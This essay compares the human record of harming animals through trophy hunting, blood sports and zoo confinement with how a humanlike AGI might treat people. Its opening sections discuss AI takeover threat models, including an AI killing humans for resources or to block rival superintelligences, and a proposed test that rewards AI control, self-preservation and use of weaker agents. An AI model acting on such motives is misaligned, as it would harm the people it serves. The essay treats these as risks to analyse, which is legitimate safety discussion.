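# Harm to animals from curiosity, sport and display, and what it suggests about humanlike AGI

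## What is harm without material need, and why compare it with AGI?

People kill, injure and confine animals for many purposes. Farming, pest control and testing medicines serve bodily or economic needs. Trophy hunting, bullfighting, menageries and some laboratory research do not obviously serve such needs, yet they have continued for centuries, often among people who were well fed and safe. Lawyers and philosophers have long debated these practices, mostly as "unnecessary suffering". More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have become interested in this record because it is the largest body of evidence on how an intelligent species treats much weaker beings. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it an imperfect analogy for how superintelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary people, but the best one we can observe.

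### Material need, curiosity, sport and display

Harm here means death, injury, pain or confinement. It serves a material need when it helps people get food, clothing, shelter or income, or protects their health or safety. A family that would otherwise go hungry has such a need when it shoots a deer, and so does a villager who kills a leopard that has been preying on children.

Three other motives matter for the comparison with AI:

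- **Curiosity** is the wish to find something out. It is intrinsic when finding out is the whole point, and instrumental when a person wants the knowledge for some further goal. A physiologist who opens a living frog just to see how its heart works is acting from intrinsic curiosity. A toxicologist who doses rats to find a safe level of weedkiller is acting from instrumental curiosity, and the work serves health.
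- **Sport** is the enjoyment of a chase, a contest or a fight, whether a person takes part or watches.
- **Display** is the showing of an animal, a person or a trophy to others, for interest or prestige. A lion's head on a wall and a lion in a cage are both on display, though the owner of the head mostly wants admiration and the visitor to the cage mostly wants to look.

In practice these motives mix with material ones. A trophy hunter may eat the meat of an antelope he killed for its horns. A zoo earns money and pays its keepers. An experiment done to learn how nerves work may lead to a drug. Income is the hardest of these to deal with, since almost anything people enjoy will support somebody who sells it. It makes more sense to look at what the paying customer wants, because if the seller's wages counted as material need, bullfighting would serve it just as ploughing does.

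One way to test whether a practice depends on material need is to ask whether it would continue if people could get its material benefits some other way. If a hunter could get the same weight of venison from a butcher and still went hunting, meat was not the motive. Similarly, we can ask whether a zoo would still keep elephants if its income were guaranteed, or whether anyone would still want to run a laboratory experiment if there were another route to the same drug. The answer will often be "partly", so the test measures how much a practice depends on material need rather than dividing practices into two kinds. It works worst for basic research, which aims at understanding with no particular application in view, because nobody can provide another source for a benefit that hasn't been foreseen.

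The test also does not settle whether a harm is wrong. A harm may be indefensible even if it serves a material need, or have a serious defence even if it does not, for instance that the fees pay for conservation.

### "Unnecessary suffering" in law and ethics

Anti-cruelty law draws a similar distinction, though in a different place. In England and Wales, the *Animal Welfare Act 2006* makes it an offence to cause a protected animal to suffer unnecessarily if the person knew, or ought to have known, that the act was likely to cause suffering. To decide whether suffering was unnecessary, courts consider whether the person could reasonably have avoided or reduced it, whether the conduct complied with any relevant licence or code, and how a reasonably competent and humane person would have behaved. They also consider whether the conduct had a legitimate purpose, such as benefiting the animal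 or protecting a person or property, and whether the suffering was proportionate to that purpose. A protected animal is a vertebrate that is of a commonly domesticated kind, under human control, or not living wild. A wild grouse on a moor is none of these, so the offence does not cover shooting it.

In *Animals as Property* (1996), the American law professor Gary Francione criticized this kind of rule. He argued that animals are legally property, and that courts assume owners know best how to use what they own. Judges therefore take the *use* of animals for granted and ask only whether a particular *treatment* serves that use. If eating cattle is acceptable, then castrating and dehorning them counts as necessary whenever farmers think it makes the animals better to eat. Almost every American state statute also exempts food production, scientific experiments, hunting and trapping by name.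 The law then forbids only pain inflicted outside any accepted institution, which one nineteenth-century court described as serving "a malignant or vindictive temper".

Francione's later essay, The Philosopher's *Animals Property and Personhood*, says the law prohibits only "unnecessary unnecessary suffering". If "unnecessary" had its everyday meaning, the essay argues, the law would prohibit nearly every accepted use of animals. It estimates that people kill about 80 billion land animals and perhaps a trillion sea animals a year for food, and argues that because people could eat well without them, the only justifications are taste and habit. It considers sport, circuses and zoos even harder to justify. Francione calls every use "transparently frivolous" except the medical ones, which are the search for cures for serious illness and transplants such as a pig's heart valve. Francione opposes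 even those, on the ground that any conscious being has an interest in continuing to live. Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher who based moral concern for animals on their capacity to suffer, thought that a painless death did an animal no wrong. Counting death as a harm follows Francione rather than Bentham. Otherwise, killing an animal for a trophy with a clean shot would not count as harm.

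The charge is about half right as a description of the law. *The Rights of Animals*, a short primer on American law, notes that state statutes go well beyond banning beatings and also impose duties of care. In New York, for example, transporting an animal in cruel conditions can be a crime even when the conditions result from neglect. The British Act is a clearer counterexample. It bans animal fights outright, along with betting on them, training animals for them and, without a reasonable excuse, attending them. Courts don't have to decide whether the animals suffered more than the fight required, because the use itself is banned, and Francione's account leaves little room for such a ban. The account holds up well for uses that remain lawful, though. The same Act requires keepers to meet an animal's needs, including its need to behave normally, but it also directs courts to consider "any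 lawful purpose for which the animal is kept".

The New Republic's *Slaughterhouse Jive*, a review of Francione's work, states the underlying moral rule that nobody should make animals suffer "merely for our pleasure, amusement, or convenience". Most people would agree, but the word "merely" makes the rule hard to apply, because a hunter who eats the meat or a zoo that funds a breeding programme can always say that amusement was not the only reason. Francione's category is also wider than harm without material need, since it includes most meat eating, which feeds people even where they could eat something else. Curiosity, sport and display are a clearer test because these motives can be strong even in people who are well fed.

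### AGI, humanlike AGI and brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Neither definition refers to the system's goals.

A humanlike AGI is an AGI whose motives resemble human ones, whether its designers copied them or the system acquired them in training. Philosophers sometimes use a narrower definition. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), for example, reserves "humanlike AI" for systems similar to humans in every morally relevant respect, above all in having a humanlike consciousness. That definition suits a discussion of what people owe to machines. Humanlike motives are enough for the question of what machines might do to people, because a system with human curiosity and no feelings could still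 run a painful experiment.

Brain-like AGI is a narrower technical idea, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has done most to develop. It means an AGI built on the learning principles of the human brain. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes describes the brain as learning from a reward function, which marks some events as good and others as bad. Evolution shaped the human reward function to include innate drives such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, but programmers would choose the reward function of a brain-like AGI. Such an AGI could therefore learn as people do without being humanlike, because it could want nothing that people want.

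Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, get their abilities differently. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of an enormous quantity of human text, and it then writes what it predicts a person would write. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes stresses that humans learn very differently. Someone who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but joins it only if some desire, for ice cream or for fitting in, makes joining attractive. A brain-like AGI would likewise copy people only when it wanted to, and everything it did would trace back to past and present reward.

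Byrnes estimates that 99% of a language model's competence comes from imitation, and illustrates this with probabilities, which he admits are invented, of solving a hard mathematical problem: 10⁻⁵⁰ for an untrained model, 0.1% for a pretrained one and 30% for a fully trained one. By those numbers, pretraining accounts for about 156 of the 164 doublings in the probability of success, or 95%. The later stages include reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for reaching correct answers. A commenter on Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) objected that the estimate may be going out of date because developers now use much more reinforcement learning. Byrnes had already allowed that it might, and thinks that such a change would make language models more dangerous. The contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning is therefore best read as one of degree.

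A humanlike AGI could arise in two ways. A language model could pick up curiosity or a desire for status from the text it imitates, because human desires and habits come with humanlike behaviour. A brain-like AGI would have these motives only if its reward function produced them, so its designers would have to choose which drives to give it.

### The argument and its rival

*But why would the AI kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the two usual reasons for fearing a powerful AI: it could use more resources for its own goals, and people left alone might build a second superintelligence to compete with it. This leaves open whether people would be safe from an AGI in abundance, if neither reason applied. An agent has abundance when it can meet all its material needs at negligible cost. For an AGI, those needs would be things like electricity, computing hardware and protection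 against attack. An AI with a goal that more resources would always advance might never reach abundance, in which case the usual reasons would still apply.

The comparison with animals suggests that they might not be:

1. Humans harm weaker beings even when they lack nothing.
2. The motives for this harm are curiosity, sport and display.
3. A humanlike AGI would share these motives and be far stronger than people.
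4. So abundance alone would not make people safe.

The conclusion removes one reason for confidence but leaves open how likely harm would be. That depends on whatever else restrains the AGI, such as sympathy, law or the wish to be well thought of. The argument also assumes that a humanlike AGI would see people roughly as people see animals. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists animal ethics as only one of several partial analogies, along with the obligations between parents and children. An AGI that regarded people as its parents might behave quite differently.

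Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) draw a stronger lesson from the same record in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*. They see a mark of high intelligence in the way humans both care for animals and use them, and propose a "Shepherd Test" that an AI passes by treating weaker agents the same way. Their formal criterion requires high scores for control, self-preservation and the use of others, and a level of care between a lower and an upper bound. They also expect an AI that passes to avoid "domesticating" people, but the criterion does not ensure this. The human mixture of care and use may also come less from intelligence than from particular human drives, which an equally intelligent system could lack.

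The same facts can also support the opposite inference. People could wipe out a great many species, but they mostly ignore them. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, another Effective Altruism Forum essay, sorts relations between species into mutual benefit (people and bees), avoidance (people and jellyfish) and indifference (people and plankton). It argues that catastrophe is rare among these relations, and that greater capability would make peaceful options easier for an AGI, as well as destructive ones. People who lack nothing also protect animals, at some expense, and Elon Musk has compared humanity's prospects under AGI with those of chimpanzees under humans.

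The essay concedes that indifference can destroy by accident, as it has in the rainforests. A bigger weakness here is that it counts species, whereas curiosity, sport and display target the animals that people find interesting. People don't display plankton because nobody wants to look at them, but an AGI with human motives would probably find the species that built it interesting. Protection is selective in the same way. The website If Anyone Builds It, in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, observes that people rally to protect pandas while the giant earwig dies out unnoticed, and that many would gladly re-engineer a parasite whose habits disgust them. An AGI that preserved humanity this selectively might remove loneliness, or music, from human life. The site's more basic objection, and its main one, is that it expects an AI to end up with strange desires of its own, which would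 make the human record with animals, good or bad, a poor guide to its behavior.

Each step of the argument therefore depends on separate questions, some historical and some about machines.

| Step | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Humans harm weaker beings even when they lack nothing | What have menageries and zoos cost the animals in them? Do such harms fade as societies grow richer? Have people suffered them too? |
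| The motives are curiosity, sport and display | Why do people hunt for trophies? Why did they enjoy blood sports, and why did many countries ban them? How much animal experimentation comes from curiosity? |
| A humanlike AGI would share these motives and be far stronger | Which human drives would such an AGI have? |
| Abundance alone would not make people safe | Would a curious AGI protect people or experiment on them? Would it harm them for status, or keep them on display? How well does the human record predict its behaviour? |

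## Why do people hunt for trophies?

Trophy hunting means killing an animal to keep and display part of it, usually the head, horns or hide. In 2015, an American killed a lion known as Cecil in Zimbabwe, which caused a worldwide argument about trophy hunting. Most of the argument was about whether such hunts help or harm the species. Fewer people asked why someone would pay thousands of dollars to kill a lion they didn't need for food.

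### Which animals trophy hunters choose

Most predators of vertebrates take easy prey, mainly the young and the weak. *Trophy hunters pay more to target larger-bodied carnivores* (Mihalik, Bateman and Darimont, 2019) points out that human hunters tend instead to target large species, and large adults of breeding age within each species. Trophy hunters in particular look for the heaviest bodies and the longest horns, for rare species, and often for carnivores that hardly anybody eats. Export restrictions would also prevent many who hire a guide abroad from taking the meat home.

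Nutrition does not explain these choices. A person hunting for food would do better with small, common animals, and would leave wolves alone.

### Costly signalling

*Why men trophy hunt* (Darimont, Codding and Hawkes, 2017) proposes that hunters accept the costs because doing so shows other people something about them. The proposal draws on costly signalling, the biologist Amotz Zahavi's 1975 idea that an animal or a person can prove a hidden quality by bearing a burden that those without the quality could not easily bear. For example, a male bird that sings in the open exposes himself to predators. This is riskier for a weak male, so females can trust the song as a sign of strength.

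A signal of strength is honest if only the strong gain by sending it. This happens when *c*₁ < *b* < *c*₂, where *b* is the benefit of signalling, *c*₁ is what a strong individual loses by it, and *c*₂ is what a weak one loses. If everybody lost less than *b*, the weak would signal too and the audience would learn nothing from the signal.

A modern trophy hunter mostly spends money and time. Rifles and guides have removed most of the danger and difficulty, but a hunt for an endangered species can be extremely expensive. Even someone who hunts close to home gives up paid work to hold out for the largest stag, and passes over animals that would be easier to kill for meat. The audience probably consists of friends, family, colleagues and other hunters, and the internet has added strangers around the world. Darimont and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has detailed data on who is watching.

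The audience learns that the hunter is well off, and perhaps that he has the abilities that made him so, but it learns little about his strength or courage. His reward is status, which some hunting associations award formally. Two American ones, Safari Club International and the Boone and Crockett Club, run elaborate scoring systems for trophies. Darimont and colleagues compare trophy hunting with the display of expensive cars and jewellery, a kind of competition for standing that the economist Thorstein Veblen described in 1899.

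*The Handicap Principle*, a 2019 critique of Zahavi's idea, argues that a signal can be honest even if it costs everyone the same, as long as high-quality individuals gain more from it. For instance, two men might pay the same price for a lion hunt, but only one might have business partners whom it would impress. This criticism weakens the claim that hunters choose an animal *because* it is costly, but it doesn't rule out the status explanation.

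### Turtle hunting among the Meriam

Darimont and colleagues' main example is the Meriam people of Mer, an island of about 430 people in Australia's Torres Strait. The Meriam get green turtles in two ways. *The hunting handicap* (Bliege Bird, Smith and Bird, 2001) recorded who used each method and how much food they got from it.

| | Hunting at sea | Collecting on the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Men aged 16 to 47 | Men, women and children; 21% of collections include women |
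| Method | A crew chases the turtle by boat until it tires, and a man jumps onto it with a rope tied to his arm | People wait for a turtle to come ashore to lay eggs, then flip it over and tie its flippers |
| Energy kept after sharing, turtles for households | 814 kcal an hour | 5,068 kcal an hour |
| Energy kept after sharing, turtles for feasts | −1,633 kcal an hour | 1,329 kcal an hour |

The energy figures are for the nesting season, when both methods are possible. The feast figure for hunting is negative because hunters keep none of the meat and pay for fuel, which the researchers counted as the meat the money could have bought. Netting sardines would feed the guests more reliably. But a feast draws about 175 people on average, and they generally know who led the hunt.

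There is a similar contrast on the reef at low tide. Men spend 63% of their foraging time there spearing fish, which yields about 292 kcal an hour, while women spend 76% of theirs collecting shellfish, which yields 1,492 kcal an hour. Everyone the researchers interviewed was willing to name the island's best spearfishers, but nobody would name the best shellfish collectors, because the interviewees thought a large shellfish harvest depended only on working long hours.

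Smith, Bliege Bird and Bird (2003), in *The benefits of costly signaling*, then looked for the rewards of turtle hunting. They used births at each age to project that a hunter would have 4.0 surviving children by age 50, compared with 1.7 for other men. Among men aged 30 and over, 20% of hunters were childless, compared with 41% of other men. The mothers of hunters' children were also more likely to have a reputation as hard workers, which the Meriam value in a spouse.

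Family background does not seem to explain why turtle hunters have more children. In 17 pairs of brothers of similar age, the hunters averaged 3.1 children and their non-hunting brothers 1.2. Food does not seem to explain it either, since hunters give most of the meat away. Six men known as excellent fishermen who did not hunt turtles averaged 0.7 children, while seven who also hunted turtles averaged 4.3. Gratitude is also an unlikely cause, because collectors supply more turtle than hunters do and get no special recognition for it.

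The evidence has gaps. Healthier men may be better at both hunting and attracting partners, and Smith and colleagues could not rule this out without an experiment. The women they interviewed mentioned fishing and hard work among the things they wanted in a husband, but not turtle hunting. Smith and colleagues suspect that hunting raises a man's standing among other men, and that women respond to that standing. Darimont and colleagues report that hunters marry earlier, but the study measured the age at which men had their first child. Among men who were fathers, the gap of 1.4 years was not statistically significant. It became clear only when the analysis included men who had no children yet.

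Costly signalling is a good explanation of turtle hunting on Mer, but researchers disagree more sharply about whether it explains subsistence hunting in other societies. Some argue that Hadza men in Tanzania and Ache men in Paraguay care more about feeding people than about showing off.

*Why men trophy hunt* extends this account to tourists with rifles, but it is a short opinion piece that reports no new data. Its predictions are useful mainly because they could be proved wrong. It predicts that hunters give more status to those who kill larger or rarer animals. It would count against the account if surveys found no such difference, or if hunters paid just as much for animals that they could never show or mention to anyone. The account also predicts that trophy hunting will decline if governments or the public make trophies less impressive.

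### Do hunters pay more for costlier animals?

Mihalik and colleagues tested a related prediction, that hunters pay more for animals that seem harder or riskier to hunt, or less rewarding as food. They collected 721 prices for guided hunts from the websites of 471 businesses in the United States and Canada, covering 15 species that Safari Club International requires for one of its awards. They subtracted charter flights and licence fees, then divided by the length of the hunt to get a daily price. They compared statistical models that predicted this price from body mass, local rarity, whether the animal was a carnivore or a hoofed animal, and whether the club's record book described the hunt as difficult or dangerous.

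The best model supported only part of the prediction. The price rose with size for carnivores, from about $550 a day for the lightest species to about $1,800 for the heaviest, but stayed at about $900 for hoofed animals of any size. Neither rarity nor a reputation for danger or difficulty made a meaningful difference to the price.

The support for this is modest. The top-ranked model had a weight of 0.23, meaning roughly a 23% chance of being the best of the 15 models compared, and it was only about five times as well supported as a model with no predictors. Only five of the 15 species are carnivores, so the rise depends heavily on the brown bear and the polar bear, and the polar bear figure comes from six prices. Both bears live in remote places where guiding is expensive, which could also raise their prices. Mihalik and colleagues checked whether latitude explained the prices and found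 no sign that it did, but five species are too few to rule it out.

Data from Africa fit the theory better. Johnson, Kansky and colleagues (2010), in *Size, Rarity and Charisma*, found that trophy prices there were higher for larger species and for species officially listed as more threatened. Cats and rhinos cost more than their size or status would predict. The North American study may have missed an effect of rarity because few of its species were rare anywhere.

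Mihalik and colleagues also raise the possibility of deception. When a guide finds the animal and the client shoots it from a safe distance with a modern rifle, the photograph suggests courage and skill that the client may not have. This is compatible with the view of Darimont and colleagues, because a photograph that misleads viewers about the client's bravery can still be accurate about their wealth.

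### Skill, nature and company

Hunters usually give other reasons. In 1974 the wildlife researcher John Hendee grouped the satisfactions of hunting into affiliation, appreciation and achievement, or roughly company, nature and success. None of these requires an audience, and a person can enjoy tracking an elk for a week without telling anyone about it.

Two studies that Mihalik and colleagues summarise suggest that achievement matters especially in carnivore hunting. In hunting photographs, men posing with a dead carnivore were more likely to show a "true smile", a sign of real pleasure, than men posing with a plant-eater. On internet forums, men used more phrases about achievement when they described carnivore hunts. Both results fit costly signalling, but they fit private pride in a difficult task equally well. They also come from hunters who posted publicly, so they are weak evidence about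 hunters who don't.

The two explanations may be compatible. Costly signalling is a theory of how a desire evolved, and it does not require the hunter to think about status. If men who killed dangerous animals gained standing for thousands of generations, their descendants could have evolved to enjoy it for its own sake. Mihalik and colleagues suggest that trophy hunting, like gambling, may persist even though it no longer brings any reproductive benefit. On either explanation, the client is not hunting because he needs food or safety.

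### The trade in trophies and the import bans

A 2024 study estimated that between 2000 and 2021 countries imported 557,799 trophies from species covered by CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species (summarised in University of Oxford, *UK hunting trophies law would cause more harm than good*). That is about 25,000 a year. The number of animals was smaller because one animal can yield several trophies, but the total leaves out species the treaty does not cover and trophies that never cross a border.

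The United States is the largest importer of hunting trophies, according to *Support the ProTECT Act to Stop Trophy Hunting!* by the campaign group Born Free USA, which backs a bill to ban trophies of threatened species. Britain accounts for less than 1% of the trade, or about 116 animals a year. ShootingUK's *Hunting trophy import ban* (2026) reports that the government issued 41 import permits between July 2024 and October 2026, most often for African elephants.

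Several governments have promised to ban trophy imports, but few have done so. Belgium is the clearest exception. According to Care2's petition *France Should Follow Belgium and Finally Ban Inhumane Trophy Hunting Imports*, Belgium's parliament voted unanimously to ban imports of trophies from endangered and at-risk species, and its Constitutional Court upheld the law in December 2025.

In Britain, the governing Labour Party promised a ban in its 2024 manifesto. Eduardo Goncalves, who founded the Campaign to Ban Trophy Hunting, told The Independent that ministers could stop issuing licences in the meantime. But ShootingUK's *Hunting trophy ban timing* (2026) reports that ministers told MPs in November that the government could not impose a moratorium and would legislate when parliamentary time allowed.

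France is closer to banning trophy imports. A parliamentary committee approved a ban in 2024, but the full chamber ran out of time to debate it, according to a later text from the Assemblée nationale. The campaign coalition CAP (2026) says a government minister has since publicly backed a ban. Steynberg (2026) reports in *France’s trophy import ban slammed* that by September 2026 the government was planning restrictions for certain species, which the Namibian Chamber of Environment criticised. The European Parliament called for an end to imports in October 2022, but the European Union has not adopted a ban. Australia's government has also committed to tighter rules, and the wildlife charity Born Free (2026) was still pressing it to act in September.

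### The conservation defence

The best argument for trophy hunting is that the income can keep wild land from being turned into farms. Lions kill cattle and elephants trample crops, so a community that earns nothing from them has good reason to get rid of them and plough the land. A few hunters a year, each paying a large fee, can make it worthwhile to keep the whole habitat, including all the animals that nobody shoots. The fees also pay for patrols against poachers, and the hunts provide jobs and meat. Hunting can bring these benefits to places too remote or too plain to attract tourists with cameras. A ban would take away the income without reducing poaching or farming.

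The Oxford study gives this argument strong support. Legal trophy hunting was not a major threat to any of the 73 species and subspecies that Britain imported as trophies. About 79% of the trophies imported between 2015 and 2021 came from countries where the hunted population was stable, growing or abundant. The researchers also found cases in which hunting had protected land from agriculture or helped a threatened species increase. Many people in the countries concerned also resent being overruled. In surveys in eight African countries, reported by ShootingUK, 57% of respondents agreed that it was "neocolonial" for Britain to restrict trophies over African governments' objections.

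The same study also classed hunting as a likely local threat to brown bears, Siberian ibex, Gobi argali (a wild sheep) and bongo antelopes, and a possible one to lions, leopards, pumas and American black bears. Its conclusion is that hunting provides benefits *or could provide them*, which doesn't establish that the money arrives. Some of the intended beneficiaries oppose the hunts. Wild beim Wild's *Maasai demand ban on trophy hunting in Tanzania* (2026) describes a consultation of 652 Maasai from 24 villages that led to a call for import bans, a different model of tourism and an end to trophy hunting. This is an anti-hunting campaign site's account of one region, but it is evidence against the claim that local people generally support the hunts.

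If hunters value a species more as it becomes rarer, its price rises and it can remain worth hunting until it goes extinct. Ecologists call this the anthropogenic Allee effect, and the African prices are consistent with it.

On this evidence, the defence of trophy hunting holds only where officials set sound quotas and communities actually receive the money. The Oxford researchers suggest a "smart ban" that would allow imports only when the hunt demonstrably helps the species and its habitat, shares revenue fairly with local people and takes place in a well-governed area. Replacing the income lost to a ban would be harder. In July 2026 the French deputy Labaronne (2026) asked his government whether it planned to compensate communities that would lose money under a ban while foreign aid was shrinking.

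### Motive, benefit and shame

Even if trophy hunting helped conservation as much as its defenders claim, that would not make conservation the hunter's motive. The wages and meat meet the material needs of local people, not those of the hunter. A hunter who only wanted to protect the habitat could pay the fee and leave the lion alive.

Opponents of import bans predict that hunters will stop coming, or pay less, if they cannot take the trophy home. But someone who came for the forest, the company or the stalk would lose very little under a ban. The more income a ban would destroy, the more of the demand must come from the wish to own and show the trophy. Darimont and colleagues note that demand for lion hunts probably fell after several governments banned imports of lion remains, although the hunts themselves stayed legal.

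Darimont and colleagues end by suggesting that shame might work in the same way. If hunters want status, a trophy that brings contempt is worth less to them than one that brings admiration. The researchers predicted that hunters would boast less about lion hunts on social media after the public anger over Cecil, but they did not test this.

How well shame works would depend on whose opinion the hunter cares about. Safari Club International still offers dozens of awards despite widespread public disapproval. To qualify for its World Hunting Award, a member must win 11 of its Grand Slam awards and 17 other awards at diamond level, among further honours. A hunter who wants the admiration of other trophy hunters may care little if strangers despise him.

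## What have menageries and zoos cost the animals on show?

Unlike trophy hunters, menageries and zoos display living animals, so the harms include years of confinement as well as deaths that visitors never see. Some adults are killed during captures, and some healthy animals are killed because a zoo has no room for them.

### From royal gifts to conservation

In 1235, the Holy Roman Emperor Frederick II sent three big cats to Henry III of England, who kept them at the Tower of London. The king of Norway later sent a polar bear, which fished in the Thames on a long rope. In 1255, Louis IX of France added an elephant, which died about two years later. Henry had no material need for any of these gifts, but they showed that the giver could obtain rare animals from far away and that the recipient was worth impressing.

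By the nineteenth century, showmen were making money from public curiosity. George Wombwell, a London shoemaker, began by exhibiting two boa constrictors in taverns and went on to run three travelling menageries. According to a well-known story, his elephant died on the way to a fair, and when a rival advertised the only living elephant there, Wombwell advertised the only dead one and drew the bigger crowd.

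Zoological societies gave the display of animals a public purpose. The New York Zoological Society opened the Bronx Zoo in 1899 to teach the public, study animals and preserve wildlife. In 1907 it sent 15 bison to a reserve in Oklahoma, after hunters had nearly exterminated the species. American zoos of this period saw themselves as centres of education and conservation, but they were always in the entertainment business too (World Economic Forum, 2014).

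Zoos adopted conservation as their official mission much later. Meireles, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues (2026), in *Aging populations threaten conservation goals of zoos*, date the worldwide commitment to 1993, and the European Union gave its zoos a legal mandate in 1999. But the older motives remain. In *Baboon Population Management*, its answers to public questions, Nuremberg Zoo lists appeal to visitors among its criteria for choosing species.

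### The capture trade

Most of the exotic animals in nineteenth-century zoos came from the wild. The leading dealer was Carl Hagenbeck of Hamburg, who supplied zoos and circuses in Europe and America and ran touring exhibitions of people. In 1907 he opened a zoo with moats instead of bars, and many other zoos copied the design.

Buyers wanted young animals because adults were dangerous to catch and hard to transport. But elephants and rhinos defend their calves, so hunters often killed the adults first. In memoirs published in 1908, Hagenbeck described horsemen in Sudan who chased elephants, cut the tendons in an adult's hind legs with a sword and then seized the young. Caravans took the calves to the Red Sea, and many captives died on the way.

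The dealers' customers knew about the killing. In 1902 William Hornaday, the director of the Bronx Zoo, wrote to Hagenbeck about forty adult Indian rhinos that hunters had killed to capture four calves. Hornaday wanted to keep this quiet because he thought newspapers would condemn the whole business if they found out. The historian Nigel Rothfels discusses the letter in *Savages and Beasts* (2002). Hunters killed ten adults for each calf in this case, but it may not be typical, and nobody kept a general count.

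### Survival in zoos

The worst survival figures come from elephants. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) compared 786 females that lived in zoos between 1960 and 2005 with 1,089 African elephants in Amboseli National Park in Kenya and 2,905 Asian elephants that worked for a Burmese timber company.

| | Zoos | Comparison population |
|---|---|---|
| Median lifespan, African females | 16.9 years (zoo-born) | 56.0 years in Amboseli, or 35.9 counting deaths caused by people |
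| Median lifespan, Asian females | 18.9 years (zoo-born) | 41.7 years in the timber company (captive-born) |
| Chance that an Asian female's first pregnancy produces a calf that lives to age one | 42% | 83% |

The zoo figure for African elephants is uncertain, because too few zoo-born females had died for the researchers to put an upper limit on it. But adult death rates were also higher in zoos. In 2005, after years of improvement, an adult African female in a zoo still had 2.8 times the risk of death that an Amboseli female faced from natural causes.

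Asian elephants born in zoos died younger as adults than those imported from the wild, which typically arrived at about three years old. Clubb and colleagues infer that something before birth or in early infancy does lasting damage, and suspect stress, obesity or both. Moving an Asian elephant between zoos also raised its risk of death for four years.

*Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence* (Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo and wild records for 59 mammal species and found that 84% of them lived longer in zoos, including every carnivore studied. It defined longevity as the age by which 90% of the animals alive at age one had died.

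These results are compatible. Zoos protect animals from predators, hunger and disease, which kill many small, fast-breeding mammals in the wild. An adult elephant in a well-protected park faces few of those dangers, so it gains less from a zoo's protection. In Tidière and colleagues' statistical model, longevity in zoos (*Z*) is related to longevity in the wild (*W*) roughly by *Z* = *kW*ᵇ, where *k* is a constant and *b* is less than 1. The ratio *Z*/*W* therefore shrinks as *W* grows, and for the longest-lived species the benefit can disappear.

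The two studies also measured different things. Tidière and colleagues counted only animals that reached their first birthday, so their results leave out infant deaths and the surplus young males that some zoos kill in their first year. They also used only generations in which every animal had already died, so their results for long-lived species reflect older standards of care. Care has since improved for at least some animals. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions* (2023) covers four species, including bottlenose dolphins and polar bears, and reports that females in zoos now have life expectancies 1.65 to 3.55 times those of wild females.

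### What lifespan leaves out

A polar bear can live a long time in a zoo and still live badly. Many pace the same route over and over, which may begin as an attempt to escape. The bears that pace do so for about half the time they are observed.

Some carnivores cope with captivity much better than others. In 2003 the biologists Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason found that the species that roamed most widely in the wild paced more in captivity and lost more of their infants. They drew on behaviour studies from about 40 zoos, Susan Milius reported in Science News. They had expected the animals most dependent on hunting to do worst, according to *Can Zoos Ever Be Big Enough for Large Wild Animals?*, a review of tiger welfare. A typical polar bear enclosure is about a millionth the size of the bear's smallest range in the wild, Scientific American noted.

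Mason later returned to the question with new data and other colleagues. *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles* (Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that species with large ranges pace more, but the link was weak, and range size did not predict deaths among the young. Dividing the distance a species travels in a day by an estimate of the distance around its yearly range gave better predictions. A red fox scores 1.17 because it covers most of its territory all the time, while a giant panda, which uses one small area for a while and then moves on, scores 0.04.

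Across 19 species, this ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in time spent pacing, or 44% without the polar bear. Species that move on in this way also lost more of their young in zoos. Bandeli and colleagues conclude that larger enclosures would not be enough. An animal that wanders has to decide when to leave and where to go, and captivity takes those decisions away. That this loss causes the harm is still a hypothesis, and the animals may instead be missing novelty or mental challenge.

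Longer life does not guarantee better health either. *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* (2026) reports that zoo penguins lived to a median of nearly 21 years, compared with 13.5 in the wild, but aged faster, judging by chemical marks on DNA that change with age. Tidière and colleagues warn against treating their survival figures as an ethical verdict. They leave open whether an animal born in a zoo experiences its enclosure as a loss of freedom or as a safe place.

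### Surplus animals

Good care creates a further problem, because animals that live longer leave less room for young ones. Meireles and colleagues found that across 774 mammal populations in North American and European zoos, the share of old animals rose between 1970 and 2023 while the share of juveniles fell. Many zoos respond by preventing births. Others let their animals breed and kill those they cannot house. In 2014 Lesley Dickie, then head of the European zoo association, told the BBC that European zoos killed perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 animals of all sizes a year.

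Nuremberg Zoo killed twelve healthy Guinea baboons on 29 July 2025. The group had grown to 43 in an enclosure meant for 25, and crowding had led to more fights and bite wounds. The zoo says it had looked for alternatives since 2011. Contraceptives left females permanently infertile, so it stopped using them in 2018. Only two zoos had taken any of the baboons, 16 in all. Offers from Wales, India, Slovenia and Austria did not lead to transfers, mostly because the zoo did not get the details it wanted about living conditions. It also could not release the baboons, because it knew of no safe habitat for them.

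Staff chose which baboons to kill based on age, sex and fitness, and spared pregnant and nursing females. They shot the animals in transport crates, where, according to the zoo, the baboons explored their surroundings and showed no fear. Killing them with drugs would have made the meat unsafe for the zoo's lions and tigers, which ate it afterwards. The zoo reports that the remaining baboons are calmer.

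Most of the alternatives failed for practical reasons, but the zoo rejected sterilisation on principle. Sterilising the group and letting it die out would have spared the twelve, although the crowding would have lasted for years. The zoo refused because it wanted a breeding population in reserve while wild numbers fell, and because it regards mating and raising young as basic needs. The German Animal Welfare Federation replies in *Baboon killing* that a reserve population has little purpose if the animals can only live in zoos.

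*Nürnberger Tiergarten* (Knauth, 2026) reported a year later that prosecutors had received nearly 800 criminal complaints and were still investigating. German law forbids killing an animal without reasonable cause, but no court had ruled on whether lack of space qualifies.

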